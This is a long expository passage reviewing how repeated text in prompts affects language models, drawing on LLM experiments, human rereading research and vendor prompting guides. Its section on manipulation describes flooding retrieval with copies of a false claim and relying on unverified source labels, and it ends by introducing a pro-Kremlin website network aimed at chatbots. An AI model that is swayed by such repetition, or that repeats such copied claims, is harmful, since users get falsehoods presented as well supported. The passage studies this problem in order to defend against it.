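The experiment made models choose between two options without reasoning first. In a separate test without repetition, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice when neither table had a source. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%, while Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59%. Some models might therefore be more cautious about a repeated claim if they had that option.

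### Copies without a contradiction

Repetition seems to matter much less when the documents agree. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) asked open models 1,900 questions about fictional events. The models could answer only 1% to 3% of such questions without a document, so nearly every correct answer came from the documents.

Each prompt contained up to five documents that supported the right answer. These were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres, such as a news article, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. Neither copies nor paraphrases significantly increased the share of correct answers, but documents from different genres raised it by 17% to 47%.

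This is one of the most direct tests of whether repeating a document makes answers follow it more closely, and it found no clear benefit for short factual questions. GPT-4o could answer every question from a single document, so a second copy may have had little to clarify. The result could be different for harder questions that require a model to combine distant clauses.

The gain from different genres may occur because a second document presents the facts differently, making the answer easier to extract. Here too, it adds no independent evidence that the facts are true, since all the documents about an event describe the same invented facts.

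Together, the two sets of results suggest that a second copy has more influence on which claim a model chooses than on how well it understands that claim. In Ana's case, repeating the agent's note could make the model more likely to answer 990 euros without helping it use the lease.

### Do models rate repeated statements as truer?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by text-davinci-003, using statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches." Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, and then rated a second set of 32, half of which came from the first.

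On a six-point scale, earlier exposure to a statement raised its truth rating by 0.54 points in the model and 0.26 in people. It did not significantly change ratings for interest, importance or sentiment. The effect on truth disappeared in both groups when they had already rated the statement's truth in the first round.

The size of the increase depended on the starting rating. Griffin and colleagues estimated the new rating $r'$ from the old rating $r$ as

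$$r' = r + 0.54 - 0.18(r - 3.5)$$

for the model. A doubtful statement with a rating of 2 would rise to 2.81, while a plausible one with a rating of 5 would rise only to 5.27.

The result does not hold across newer models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, published in September 2026, collected 336,000 ratings from four models that played the part of social media users. Each model went through five news feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared once. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The average differences between repeated and new statements were:

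| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, which the researchers interpret as an illusory truth effect. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, most of all for importance. This looks more like a general preference for familiar statements, known as the mere exposure effect. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

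The first two patterns are less distinct than their labels imply, since Gemma's ratings for importance and sentiment also rose considerably. The number of ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers ran every simulation three times and the models gave almost identical ratings each time. The selection of surrounding posts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the rating scale and the choice of model together accounted for only 6.4%.

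Neither experiment compared one exposure with several. The 2026 study compared five exposures with none, so the first exposure might have caused most of the increase. The models also rated statements without seeing an opposing claim. A model that does not rate repeated statements as truer could still choose the more frequent of two conflicting statements.

### When agreement should count

A model should not simply ignore recurring claims, because agreement between independent sources is evidence. Suppose the registry is right about 95% of birth dates, each social media user is right about 80%, and only two dates are possible. The odds that a user is right are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the odds for the registry are 19 to 1. If $n$ independent users contradict the registry, the odds in favour of their date are

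$$\frac{4^n}{19}.$$

If one user gives a date, the probability that it is correct is 17%. The probability rises to 46% if two users give the same date and to 77% if three do. It stays at 17% if one user's post appears three times.

In the example, a second user moves the probability by 28 points, and other assumptions would give other figures, so the average shift of 33.9 points for two users in separate tables isn't obviously too large. The models' clearer mistake was to shift almost as much when the second copy came from the same user. The shift of 6.2 points for two users above one table may be too small.

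Many real sources are only partly independent. Two clerks who transcribe the same register can both reproduce an error in it, but the second transcription still helps to catch the first clerk's mistakes. Shao and colleagues point out that counting such a shared source only once discards some evidence. They included scenarios in which three reports had the same source label but contained independent errors. In all 744 scenarios, the estimates from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched those obtained by using only the first report from each source. Very capable models can therefore count too little evidence as well as too much.

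*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that most models are somewhat sensitive to whether sources depend on each other. But agreement among independent sources does not guarantee truth, since ten people can separately make the same mistake and a single dissenting report can be right.

### Telling the model about the copies

As the simplest remedy, Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify and assess the sources behind each option, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the bias, but in most cases it did not restore the preferences the models had shown without repetition. The largest Llama model was an exception. In the Qwen models, the instruction reduced the effect of a copied table more than the effect of two users who agreed, which is appropriate because a copy adds no new evidence.

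Telling models that sources share an origin helps some models but not others. In tests with news reports, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that a note that several reports came from one source had no effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. A table listing the origin of each report worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, but neither had an effect on phi4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to such information, but only when it was a reason for doubt. A false claim that the reports were independent had no effect, which is a useful defence. But after a note that the reports shared an origin, the model gave them less weight than it would have given a single report, although three copies should together count as much as one.

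### Removing or grouping copies

An operator can instead remove duplicates before they reach the model, which is easy for exact copies but much harder for reworded ones. In the same study of news reports, a program that compared articles by their wording never recognised those rewritten by a language model. Reworded articles can still sway a model, as the paraphrases in Naphade's experiment did.

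Removing repeated copies can also make a model reject true claims. Llama 3.2 benefited the most from removal when the copied claims were false, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true and false claims alike.

Schuster and colleagues add that a system should consider the sources of duplicates before removing them. If two newspapers check a figure separately and both print it, deleting one article removes the evidence that a second newspaper confirmed the figure.

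Grouping avoids this loss by keeping one copy of the content and listing every source for it. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes that systems present records this way, so that adding copies cannot change the result, whatever the model. The condition with two users above one table, which reduced the average shift from 33.9 to 6.2 points, gives an idea of the effect. For Ana, the prompt would contain the agent's note once, with a list of where it appears in the file.

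Grouping solves the problem of copies but doesn't determine how much weight to give the names in the list. It also requires a program that can tell which records make the same claim and which share an origin. A mistake could merge two independent reports or keep two versions of the same report separate.

### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not one of the tables appeared twice. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

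$$L = 0.2\,D(T_U, S_U) + 0.8\,D(T_U, S_R).$$

Here $T_U$ denotes the teacher's answer probabilities without repetition, and $S_U$ and $S_R$ denote the student's without and with repetition. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term penalises the student for losing its original source preferences, and the second penalises it when a repeated table moves its answer probabilities away from the teacher's.

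The training used 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables from newspapers and named individuals. The researchers then tested the student on government agencies and social media users, which had not appeared in training, and added an instruction to consider each source's credibility. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
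|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government and social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over no source, and its preference for government sources over social media increased.

This is a much larger improvement than instructions alone achieved in most models, but the figures combine the training with an added instruction, which may account for some of the gain. The evidence is also limited to one small model and to exact copies of tables, so a model trained this way might still respond to paraphrases. After training, the effect of two users in separate tables was closer to that of two users above one table. This makes the model more consistent, since the evidence is the same in both cases,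 but it could also lead the model to give real agreement too little weight.

### The risk of manipulation

Repetition bias gives anyone who wants to spread a false claim a reason to make more copies of it. Copies are usually easier to make than confirmation from a reliable source is to get, and some campaigns already publish the same claim on many sites. If a search program retrieves several of these pages and only one accurate page, the model may present the false claim without mentioning the disagreement.

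Source labels offer only partial protection. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing in the conversation verifies that origin. A system that groups documents by source should therefore use its own records to determine where they came from, rather than the names given in the documents.

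## Experiments on people who reread

Xu, Tao and colleagues named their method of repeating a question to a model "re-reading", after a common human habit. *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques* (Dunlosky, Rawson and colleagues, 2013) reviews surveys in which 18% of students reported rereading whole chapters and another 62% rereading parts of them.

If Ana reads her lease twice, she may notice the second time that an exemption cancels the March rent increase. A model given two copies of the lease may make the same connection. How much these improvements have in common depends on what rereading does for people.

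### Reading a text again at once

In an early experiment that Dunlosky and colleagues describe, Rothkopf (1968) gave students a passage about making leather or about Australian history. They read it zero, one, two or four times in a row. Ten minutes later, they tried to fill the gaps in a copy that was missing a tenth of its content words. Scores rose with the number of readings. In most later studies with more than one rereading, the second reading brought most of the benefit.

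Gap-filling tests measure memory for exact words, which few courses test. *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts* (Callender and McDaniel, 2009) used more realistic conditions. In four experiments, people read textbook chapters or a *Scientific American* article once or twice, then answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions or wrote summaries. With a few exceptions, an immediate second reading did not significantly raise scores for either stronger or weaker readers.

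*Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video* (MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod) summarises two common explanations for such results. Rawson (2012) did find a benefit in a similar study, and suggested from the reading times that Callender and McDaniel's participants had skimmed the text the second time. Phillips and colleagues (2016), like Callender and McDaniel, found no benefit. They interrupted people during reading to ask whether their minds were wandering, and found that this happened more often during the second reading. Both explanations could be right, since a bored reader may alternate between skimming and daydreaming.

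The benefit of rereading also depends on the type of test. In the studies that Dunlosky and colleagues review, rereading nearly always helped people who had to write down everything they remembered. It did little or nothing for multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the text. Results for questions that required understanding were mixed. In one study, rereading helped all students with factual questions, but only the more able students with questions that required them to apply what they had read.

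MacLeod and colleagues' own experiment seems more favourable to rereading. They gave 385 university students the same short lecture twice, either as text both times, as video both times, or once in each form, and then asked them ten questions with four options each. Students who read the text twice got 56% right. Those who read it once and watched the video once got 47% or 48%, depending on the order, and those who watched the video twice got 45%. The students scored 30% on a topic they had not studied, a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

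The experiment compares a second reading with a video. It doesn't measure what a second reading adds, because no group read the text only once and then took the test. Even the difference between rereading and the video may come from extra reading time. When the researchers adjusted for reading time among the three groups that had read the text at least once, they no longer differed significantly.

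The students who read twice took 357 seconds on average the first time and 322 seconds the second, so they did not obviously skim. But the researchers had excluded 66 people who finished the whole session in under 15 minutes, who probably included some of the fastest skimmers.

### Reading a text again after a delay

The timing of the second reading can reverse the result. *Distributed Learning in the Classroom* (Greving and Richter, 2019) describes an experiment by Rawson and Kintsch (2005) in which undergraduates read a 1,730-word text about storing carbon. One group read it once, another read it twice in a row, and a third reread it a week later. Some students in each group took the test right after their last reading, and others two days later.

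On the immediate test, students who had read the text twice in a row beat those who had read it once, in both recall and comprehension. Students who had waited a week between readings did no better than those who had read it once. On the test two days later, the students who had waited a week did best. *Beyond the Distributed Practice Effect* (Greving and Richter, 2021) gives the long-term benefit of waiting as 0.73 standard deviations for recall and 0.53 for comprehension. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and psychologists usually call a difference of about half a standard deviation medium-sized.

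Psychologists have proposed that a delayed second reading helps because the reader has to retrieve the first reading from memory, which strengthens the memory. Rereading after a minute requires little retrieval. The benefit may shrink if the delay is too long. In another experiment in Dunlosky and colleagues' review, people who waited four days before rereading did better on a later test than people who reread at once. People who waited three and a half weeks scored in between, and their results did not differ clearly from those of either group.

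Greving and Richter tried the method in German schools. They had 191 seventh-graders read a text about the bacterial cell twice, either in one session or a week apart, and tested them a few minutes or a week after the second reading. The average results were:

| Second reading | Ideas recalled, minutes later | Ideas recalled, a week later | Questions correct, minutes later | Questions correct, a week later |
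|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 3.9 | 1.8 | 47% | 26% |
| After a week | 2.6 | 2.3 | 35% | 30% |

The students who reread at once recalled more at first but then forgot about half of it. Those who waited between readings recalled less at first and forgot little. After a week, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the long-term advantage of waiting seen in undergraduates did not clearly appear, though a modest one remains possible. Absences had reduced the sample for these scores to 145 students, only 26 of whom had waited both between readings and before the test.

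Students who knew little about cells beforehand did worse when they waited to reread. Their chance of answering a short-answer question correctly was 10% with the delayed second reading and 18% with the immediate one. A student who understood little the first time may have had almost nothing left to build on a week later.

Like MacLeod and colleagues, Greving and Richter had no group that read the text once, so their experiment shows how the timing of a second reading matters in a classroom, but not whether the second reading was worth the time. Dunlosky and colleagues had found no experiment on rereading within a real course. They rated rereading low in utility, mainly because other techniques worked better in direct comparisons. One of these is practice testing, in which students try to recall the material instead of looking at it again.

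### Rereading and judging one's own understanding

Rereading might also help people notice what they have not understood. In *The rereading effect*, Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede (2000) had people read several texts once or twice, rate their understanding of each, and then take a test on each. In both experiments, the ratings matched the test scores more closely for people who read the texts twice.

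They measured the match with a statistic called gamma, which considers every pair of texts with different ratings and different scores. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and $D$ is the number in which it has the lower one, then

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A reader who puts eight pairs of texts in the right order and two in the wrong order has a gamma of 0.6. This was the median for the people who reread, and Rawson and colleagues note that earlier research had typically reported low values. Gamma doesn't measure overconfidence, so someone who overestimates their score by 20 points on every text can still have a gamma of 1.

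MacLeod and colleagues found that students who predicted higher scores for themselves tended to score lower, which looks like the opposite result. The correlation was −0.49 overall and −0.66 among those who had read the text twice. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one compares a single person's judgments across texts, while this one compares different people's judgments of one text. The researchers interpret the negative correlation as a sign that students expected to do better than they did, but a correlation cannot show that, for the same reason that gamma cannot. The correlation is also surprisingly strong, and another experiment should check it before anyone relies on it.

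An immediate second reading can also make people too optimistic about what they will retain. In Greving and Richter's classroom study, students who reread at once predicted more success than those who waited to reread (3.0 against 2.7 on a five-point scale), but they did no better a week later. Rereading may thus help people rank what they understand but mislead them about how long they will remember it.

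### Looking back within a sentence

Readers also reread on a much smaller scale. About 10% to 15% of eye movements in reading are regressions, which go back to a word or line the reader has already passed. Regressions take a fraction of a second, and the text is still on the page, so we can learn little about them from the memory effects of rereading a chapter.

In *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)* (2014), Schotter, Tran and Rayner prevented readers from using this second look. Forty college students read sentences on a screen while a camera tracked their eyes. In half of the conditions, the text was displayed normally. In the other half, a program replaced each word with a row of x's as soon as the reader's eyes moved past it, so looking back gave no further information.

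The students understood less when the words disappeared. In normal reading, they understood sentences about equally well whether or not they had looked back, according to the university's account of the study by Mikulak, *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once*. This is what one would expect if people look back mostly when they have failed to understand and rereading fixes the problem, so the result doesn't show that looking back is useless.

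The sentences included "garden paths", which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. An example from *Regressions during Reading*, a review of such research, is "Because Ed drinks vodka is everywhere in the house." Most readers first take vodka to be what Ed drinks, but that reading no longer fits when they reach "is everywhere". The disappearing words lowered comprehension by a similar amount in garden paths and in straightforward sentences, though one might expect a larger effect in garden paths.

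Sturt and Kwon (2018), in *Processing Information During Regressions*, point out that the result is harder to interpret because readers sometimes skip a word by accident, and the x's would have stopped them from going back to it. The loss of comprehension could come partly from words they never read properly. The experiment shows that people need access to earlier words, but it doesn't show that they use this access to correct a misinterpretation.

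Researchers have tested that more directly by changing a word after people had read it. Sturt and Kwon describe a study by Booth and Weger in which a sentence began "After you clean the table". When a reader who had read past "clean" started to look back, the program changed it to "paint". Readers later remembered the new version only if they had looked at that word again. Those readers had taken in the word a second time and updated their understanding of the sentence.

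In Sturt and Kwon's own experiment, 60 people read sentences such as one about an old house that John had ridden when he was a boy. In one condition, the program changed "house" to "horse" just before the reader reached "ridden". The sentence still seemed absurd on first reading, so readers often looked back, and found "horse", which made sense. They recovered more easily than readers for whom "house" stayed on the screen, so the word they saw on looking back helped them repair the sentence.

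*Regressions during Reading* also considers the possibility that looking back mostly gives readers more time to think, as pausing would. The experiments with changed words show that this isn't the whole explanation, but readers may sometimes look back just to delay the next word. Readers also differ in how often they look back. In a study discussed in *Regressive Saccades During Reading*, only one of four groups of competent readers did so frequently. That group appeared to write the best summaries, but it also had the best working memory, so looking back may not have been the cause.

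### The illusory truth effect

Repetition can make a statement seem truer to people as well as easier to remember. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported this illusory truth effect in 1977. They asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, whether true or false, but not for those that appeared only once.

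Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke (2010) combined 51 studies of the effect in a meta-analysis called *The Truth About the Truth*. On average, people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 69% of new ones. A single statement's rating rose somewhat less between its first and second appearance, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

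The usual explanation is fluency. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign that it is true. This habit is often reasonable, because in everyday life people probably hear a given true statement more often than any particular false alternative. It fails when someone repeats a falsehood deliberately, or when an experimenter chooses the statements.

Knowing the correct answer does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) used false statements, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised truth ratings even among people who could name the kilt when asked. They did not necessarily come to believe the statements, since a rating can rise and still be on the doubtful side of the scale.

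Warning people that a source is unreliable only partly protects them from believing its claims. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) told people that some statements came from sources that were not telling the truth. People still rated those statements as truer than new ones unless the source was especially easy to remember. It seems that people can forget who made a claim and still find it familiar.

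### Memory tests and open documents

Most of the people in these experiments no longer had the text when they took the test, so rereading could help them by preventing forgetting. This is the most important difference from repeating a prompt. A transformer answering a question about Ana's lease can draw on every word of it, and the first copy stays available while the model processes the second. If a second copy improves the answer, better memory for the lease is not a plausible explanation.

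The benefit of waiting between readings therefore has no real counterpart in a prompt. Putting unrelated text between two copies of a lease produces nothing like a person's week of forgetting and retrieval. It might well lower accuracy, as filler between evidence and question did in Du and colleagues' tests.

Recurrent models, with their fixed memory, are closer to people in this respect. In a large eye-tracking study, 180 people saw a question before reading a newspaper paragraph and another 180 saw it only afterwards. All of them answered on a new page and could not return to the paragraph (*The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, 2024). *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements* (2024) reports that those who saw the question first answered 86.9% correctly, compared with 81.2% for the others. This fits Arora and colleagues' argument about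 giving recurrent models the question first. Adding the question before the passage did not help the transformers that Shaier and colleagues tested.

A fairer human comparison for a transformer would be an open-book test in which one group reads the lease once, another reads it twice, and both can consult it while answering. The experiment would be hard to control, because the first group could reread the lease when they saw the question. Being able to reread may be why an extra reading beforehand would add little.

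### What the second reading can draw on

Rereading a text is quite similar to giving a model a second copy of it in one respect. On a second reading, a person already knows how the text ends when they read the early parts. When Ana rereads "900 euros", she remembers the exemption that comes later. A second copy can give a model the same advantage, as Springer and colleagues showed with embeddings.

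A person rereading a text, though, remembers only part of it, usually the main points, while a model still has the entire first copy available, including every number. Dunlosky and colleagues report that in several studies rereading improved people's memory for main ideas more than for details. The largest gains from repeating a prompt came in Leviathan and colleagues' list tasks, which ask for a single name at a particular place in a list, a pattern one would not expect from any human study of rereading.

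Both people and models usually gain most from the first repetition and less from further ones. In theory, a third copy adds less for models because every word in the second copy has already had access to the whole text. This explanation does not involve boredom, so the similar pattern in people and models does not imply a similar cause.

### Choosing what to reread, and knowing it

Ana would probably not reread her whole lease. She would return to the March clause, or to whichever sentence had confused her. Repeating the full prompt involves no such choice. Widjaja and colleagues' method is somewhat closer because it repeats only the least predictable tokens, but that selection doesn't depend on whether the model has misunderstood anything. Quoting a clause before answering is more like looking back than exact repetition is, because the model selects the text in response to the question.

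People also know that they have seen the text before, and this changes how they read it. In Greving and Richter's classroom study, an immediate second reading took about a quarter as long as the first, and one a week later took nearly three quarters as long. In *Assessing the rereading effect of digital reading through eye movements* (2025), Xu, Liang and colleagues asked 103 Chinese students to treat a repeated English passage as new, but they still read it faster and looked back less often.

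A standard transformer cannot skim in this way, because it runs every token of the second copy through the same layers as the first, even though the second copy is easy to predict. The finding that rereading often fails because people pay less attention the second time is therefore no reason to expect the same failure in a model. Likewise, a model's gains from a second copy are not evidence that people would benefit from rereading if they concentrated.

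A model with a single copy of the prompt is only partly like a reader in the regression experiments who faces a row of x's and can't see the earlier words. The model still has access to the earlier words, but it cannot revise the numbers it computed for them. Suppose a prompt says that John had ridden an old house, and later explains that "house" was a misprint for "horse". The list of numbers for "house" stays the same, so the model can only make the correction at later tokens. In a second copy, the model can process "house" with the explanation already available, which is closer to what Sturt and Kwon's readers did when they looked back.

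Restatement by a model differs from practice testing, though both involve writing out what a text says. Students who test themselves have to retrieve the answer from memory, which is thought to be why they remember it later. A model that quotes its source copies text that is still in the prompt, and it doesn't retain the quotation after the conversation ends. A better human comparison may be copying out the relevant clause before doing a calculation. Xue, Jacobs and Lüdtke (2020), in *What Is the Difference?*, combined rereading with restatement in people by having 25 readers paraphrase two Shakespeare sonnets aloud between readings. The readers understood the poems better afterwards, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the second reading from that of the paraphrase.

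### Confidence and belief

Rawson and colleagues found that rereading improved people's self-judgment, but there is little evidence that a second copy of a source does anything similar for a model. The closest result points the other way. Li and colleagues found that repeating a false statement made Claude 3.5 less likely to answer "uncertain". A proper test would ask a model to rate its confidence on many source-based questions, with one copy of each source and with two, and check whether the ratings predict errors better with two.

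Some language models resemble people in the outcome of the illusory truth effect. Repeating a claim without new evidence can make both treat it as more credible, and a weak source does not reliably prevent this. But the 2026 experiment with repeated statements found different patterns in different models, so the phrase "the illusory truth effect in language models" is misleading if it suggests a general trait.

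The causes probably differ as well. Fluency and forgotten sources explain the effect in people, who typically rate a statement minutes or weeks after first encountering it. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, both copies and the source's name were still in the model's prompt, so forgetting can't explain the effect. It is more likely that copying circuits give repeated text extra weight. Reminding people of a claim's source could restore information they have forgotten, but when the source's name is already in a model's prompt, it may be necessary to remove copies of the claim instead.

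## Observations of deployed systems

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish advice for developers on where to put the document and the question in a prompt. Their advice is worth having because they can test their models on a large scale, but they rarely publish the tests behind it.

### Where to put the document and the question

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current models, recommends placing documents near the top of the prompt, above the question and instructions, when the input is longer than about 20,000 tokens. According to a summary in Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google's guide for Gemini 3 also recommends putting the question after a long text, with a short phrase linking the two. For example, Ana's prompt might end with "Based on the lease above, what do I pay in April?"

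OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (April 2025) recommends stating the instructions both before and after a long document, because this worked better in OpenAI's tests than either position alone. If the instructions appear only once, the guide recommends putting them before the document, and one of its sample prompts puts the user's question there too. It gives no figures for these comparisons.

For a single copy, Anthropic and OpenAI recommend opposite orders. The models may differ, or the companies may have tested different things, since a standing rule such as "answer only from the lease" differs from a question about Ana's rent. There are theoretical reasons for each order. The published experiments on placing the question at both ends found little benefit for ordinary questions about passages.

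Cost also affects the advice on where to put documents in a prompt. Under prompt caching, a provider stores its calculations for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins with the same text. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* therefore recommends putting reusable content first. It suggests placing background documents near the end because they may change from one request to the next. A letting agency that asks many questions about one lease would save money by putting the lease first, but one that asks the same question about many leases would save money by putting the question first.

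Caching also limits which kinds of repetition are cheap. On Claude Fable 5.1, cached text costs $0.25 per million tokens, or 2.5% of the ordinary input price, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. An extra copy of a 10,000-token lease would add 10 cents to a request at the ordinary price, or a quarter of a cent if cached. But in the order lease, question, lease, question, each new question changes the text before the second lease, so the model has to process that copy again. The order lease, lease, question avoids this, but the model then processes the second copy before it reads the question.

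### The figures behind the advice

A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that putting the question last can improve quality by "up to 30%", especially in prompts with several complex documents. It does not name the model, the tasks or the measure of quality. The 30% is the best result, not the average, and it could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, so a score of 60 could rise to 78 or 90. The figure did not originate with the models that the guide covered in 2026, because *Long context prompting tips* (Willison, 2024) had already quoted it from Anthropic's documentation in August 2024.

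Anthropic disclosed much more about an earlier test of quoting, described in *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023). The company took a US government document newer than the model's training data, split it into sections, and had Claude write multiple-choice questions about each one. It then joined random sections into prompts of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens, with the relevant section at the start, middle or end.

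Most of the tests used Claude Instant 1.2, a small model. Anthropic dropped the roughly 10% of questions that the model got wrong when given only the relevant section, so the test mainly measured the harm from surrounding text. When the prompt contained a different section instead, the model still chose the right option 34% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Asking the model for relevant quotations before its answer helped in every comparison between otherwise identical prompts. Worked examples about other parts of the document also helped, but examples of general knowledge did not. For the larger Claude 2, quotations and examples together raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.1%, which Anthropic points out is a 36% reduction in errors. The combination could lower accuracy when the relevant section was at the very end of the document, possibly because the examples separated it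 from the answer.

Like the later experiments on reciting evidence, this supports the advice to quote first, but both models are now more than three years old. Anthropic still recommends quotations for long documents, saying they help the model ignore irrelevant text, but gives no newer figure.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) recommends that, for inputs longer than about 10,000 tokens, the model outline the relevant sections, restate the user's constraints, and quote or paraphrase details such as dates and thresholds. The restatement seems to be meant only for long inputs, because the guide's sample rules for concise answers tell the model not to rephrase the request unless this changes its meaning. Singh and Okcular attribute their advice to internal testing and customer feedback but report no results.

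### Less repetition of instructions

By 2026, both companies were recommending shorter prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists "Repeat yourself" among outdated practices. Earlier Claude models sometimes had to be given an instruction twice, or gave more weight to one near the end. Anthropic therefore described some of the tools in Claude Code, its programming agent, both in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and in the tools' own descriptions. It found that it could delete the duplicates.

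Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This is weak evidence about repetition, because the deleted text also included rules and examples that appeared only once. Some instructions had also contradicted each other, and removing them could have improved results enough to hide a small loss from the other deletions. Anthropic does not report the scores or the smallest loss the tests could have detected.

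OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise. Its *Using GPT-6* focuses on topics such as initiative, writing style and conflicting instructions, and does not tell users to state anything at both the start and the end of the prompt.

All of this concerns instructions, which seldom contain the facts a model needs. A newer model may need only one instruction to use the lease and still miss a connection between two distant clauses. For long documents, the companies advise arranging them well and quoting from them. Their advice does not include supplying a document twice, and they have published no comparison of one copy with two.

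### Giving an agent its task again

The original request gets further from the end of the prompt as an agent works. Each tool call adds a result, so 50 calls that return 1,000 tokens each put 50,000 tokens between the request and the agent's next step. Developers use reminders, task lists and summaries to restate all or part of the request closer to the end.

In some programming tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 requests files one at a time when it could request several together. Anthropic suggests adding a one-sentence reminder about this after every round of tool results. The operator's software sends a fresh copy each time, and Anthropic's system hides the earlier copies, so the model processes only the latest. In effect, this moves the reminder to a later position rather than repeating it. The earlier copies stay in the stored conversation, which keeps the cache usable. According to Anthropic,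 requesting files one at a time is slower and more expensive but does not affect the quality of the answer, so this reminder is not evidence about faithfulness.

Task lists restate the goal in the model's own words. OpenAI recommends that agents running GPT-5.5 track their progress with a to-do tool. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Yichao Ji, 2025) describes how Manus, a general-purpose agent, keeps rewriting a to-do file during tasks that take about 50 tool calls on average. Each rewrite puts the remaining goals near the end of the prompt, which Ji presents as a remedy for the "lost in the middle" problem. Ji does not report how often the agent succeeds without the file.

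Rewriting also gives the model repeated chances to change the task. Suppose a letting agency asks for the April rents of 40 tenants, with all exemptions applied. If one rewrite shortens this to "calculate April rents", the incomplete version is now closer to the end of the context than the original request, and the model may copy it in the next rewrite.

Summaries carry a greater risk, because they can replace the original. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, compaction condenses the earlier part into a summary. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to preserve constraints, numbers, dates and exact wording, and to stay close to the user's words while condensing its own reasoning much further. That seems sensible, because models in simulated conversations relied strongly on their own earlier mistakes.

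OpenAI's version for GPT-5.2, described by Singh and Okcular, encrypts the compacted conversation, so an operator cannot read it to check whether the age exemption is still there. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes an alternative in which the agent starts again with an empty prompt and reads its progress notes, test results and version history from files. The agent can then return to the original documents if the notes are incomplete.

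The largest published figure for reminders comes from OpenAI, which reports that three instructions raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by "close to 20%". The instructions told the model to keep going until it had solved the problem, to use its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each call. OpenAI calls them reminders, but they appear in the system prompt at the start, and the comparison was with a prompt that lacked them. The figure therefore does not measure the effect of repetition, and the gain could come entirely from the content of the instructions. OpenAI's guide also does not specify whether "20%" is relative or in percentage points. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI reports for the model, the starting score would have been about 46% in the first case and about 35% in the second.

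Developers also report that newer models need less reminding. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that earlier models may have lost track during long work, while Fable 5 applies the user's preferences throughout tasks that last for days. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra generally stays coherent in long tasks better than its predecessors. Neither company gives figures, and the best available measurements of the effect of repeating task information still come from Laban and Hayashi's simulated conversations.

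### False claims on many websites

Chatbots that search the web can retrieve the same claim from many pages, and some publishers seem to rely on this. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots and the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard cited an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

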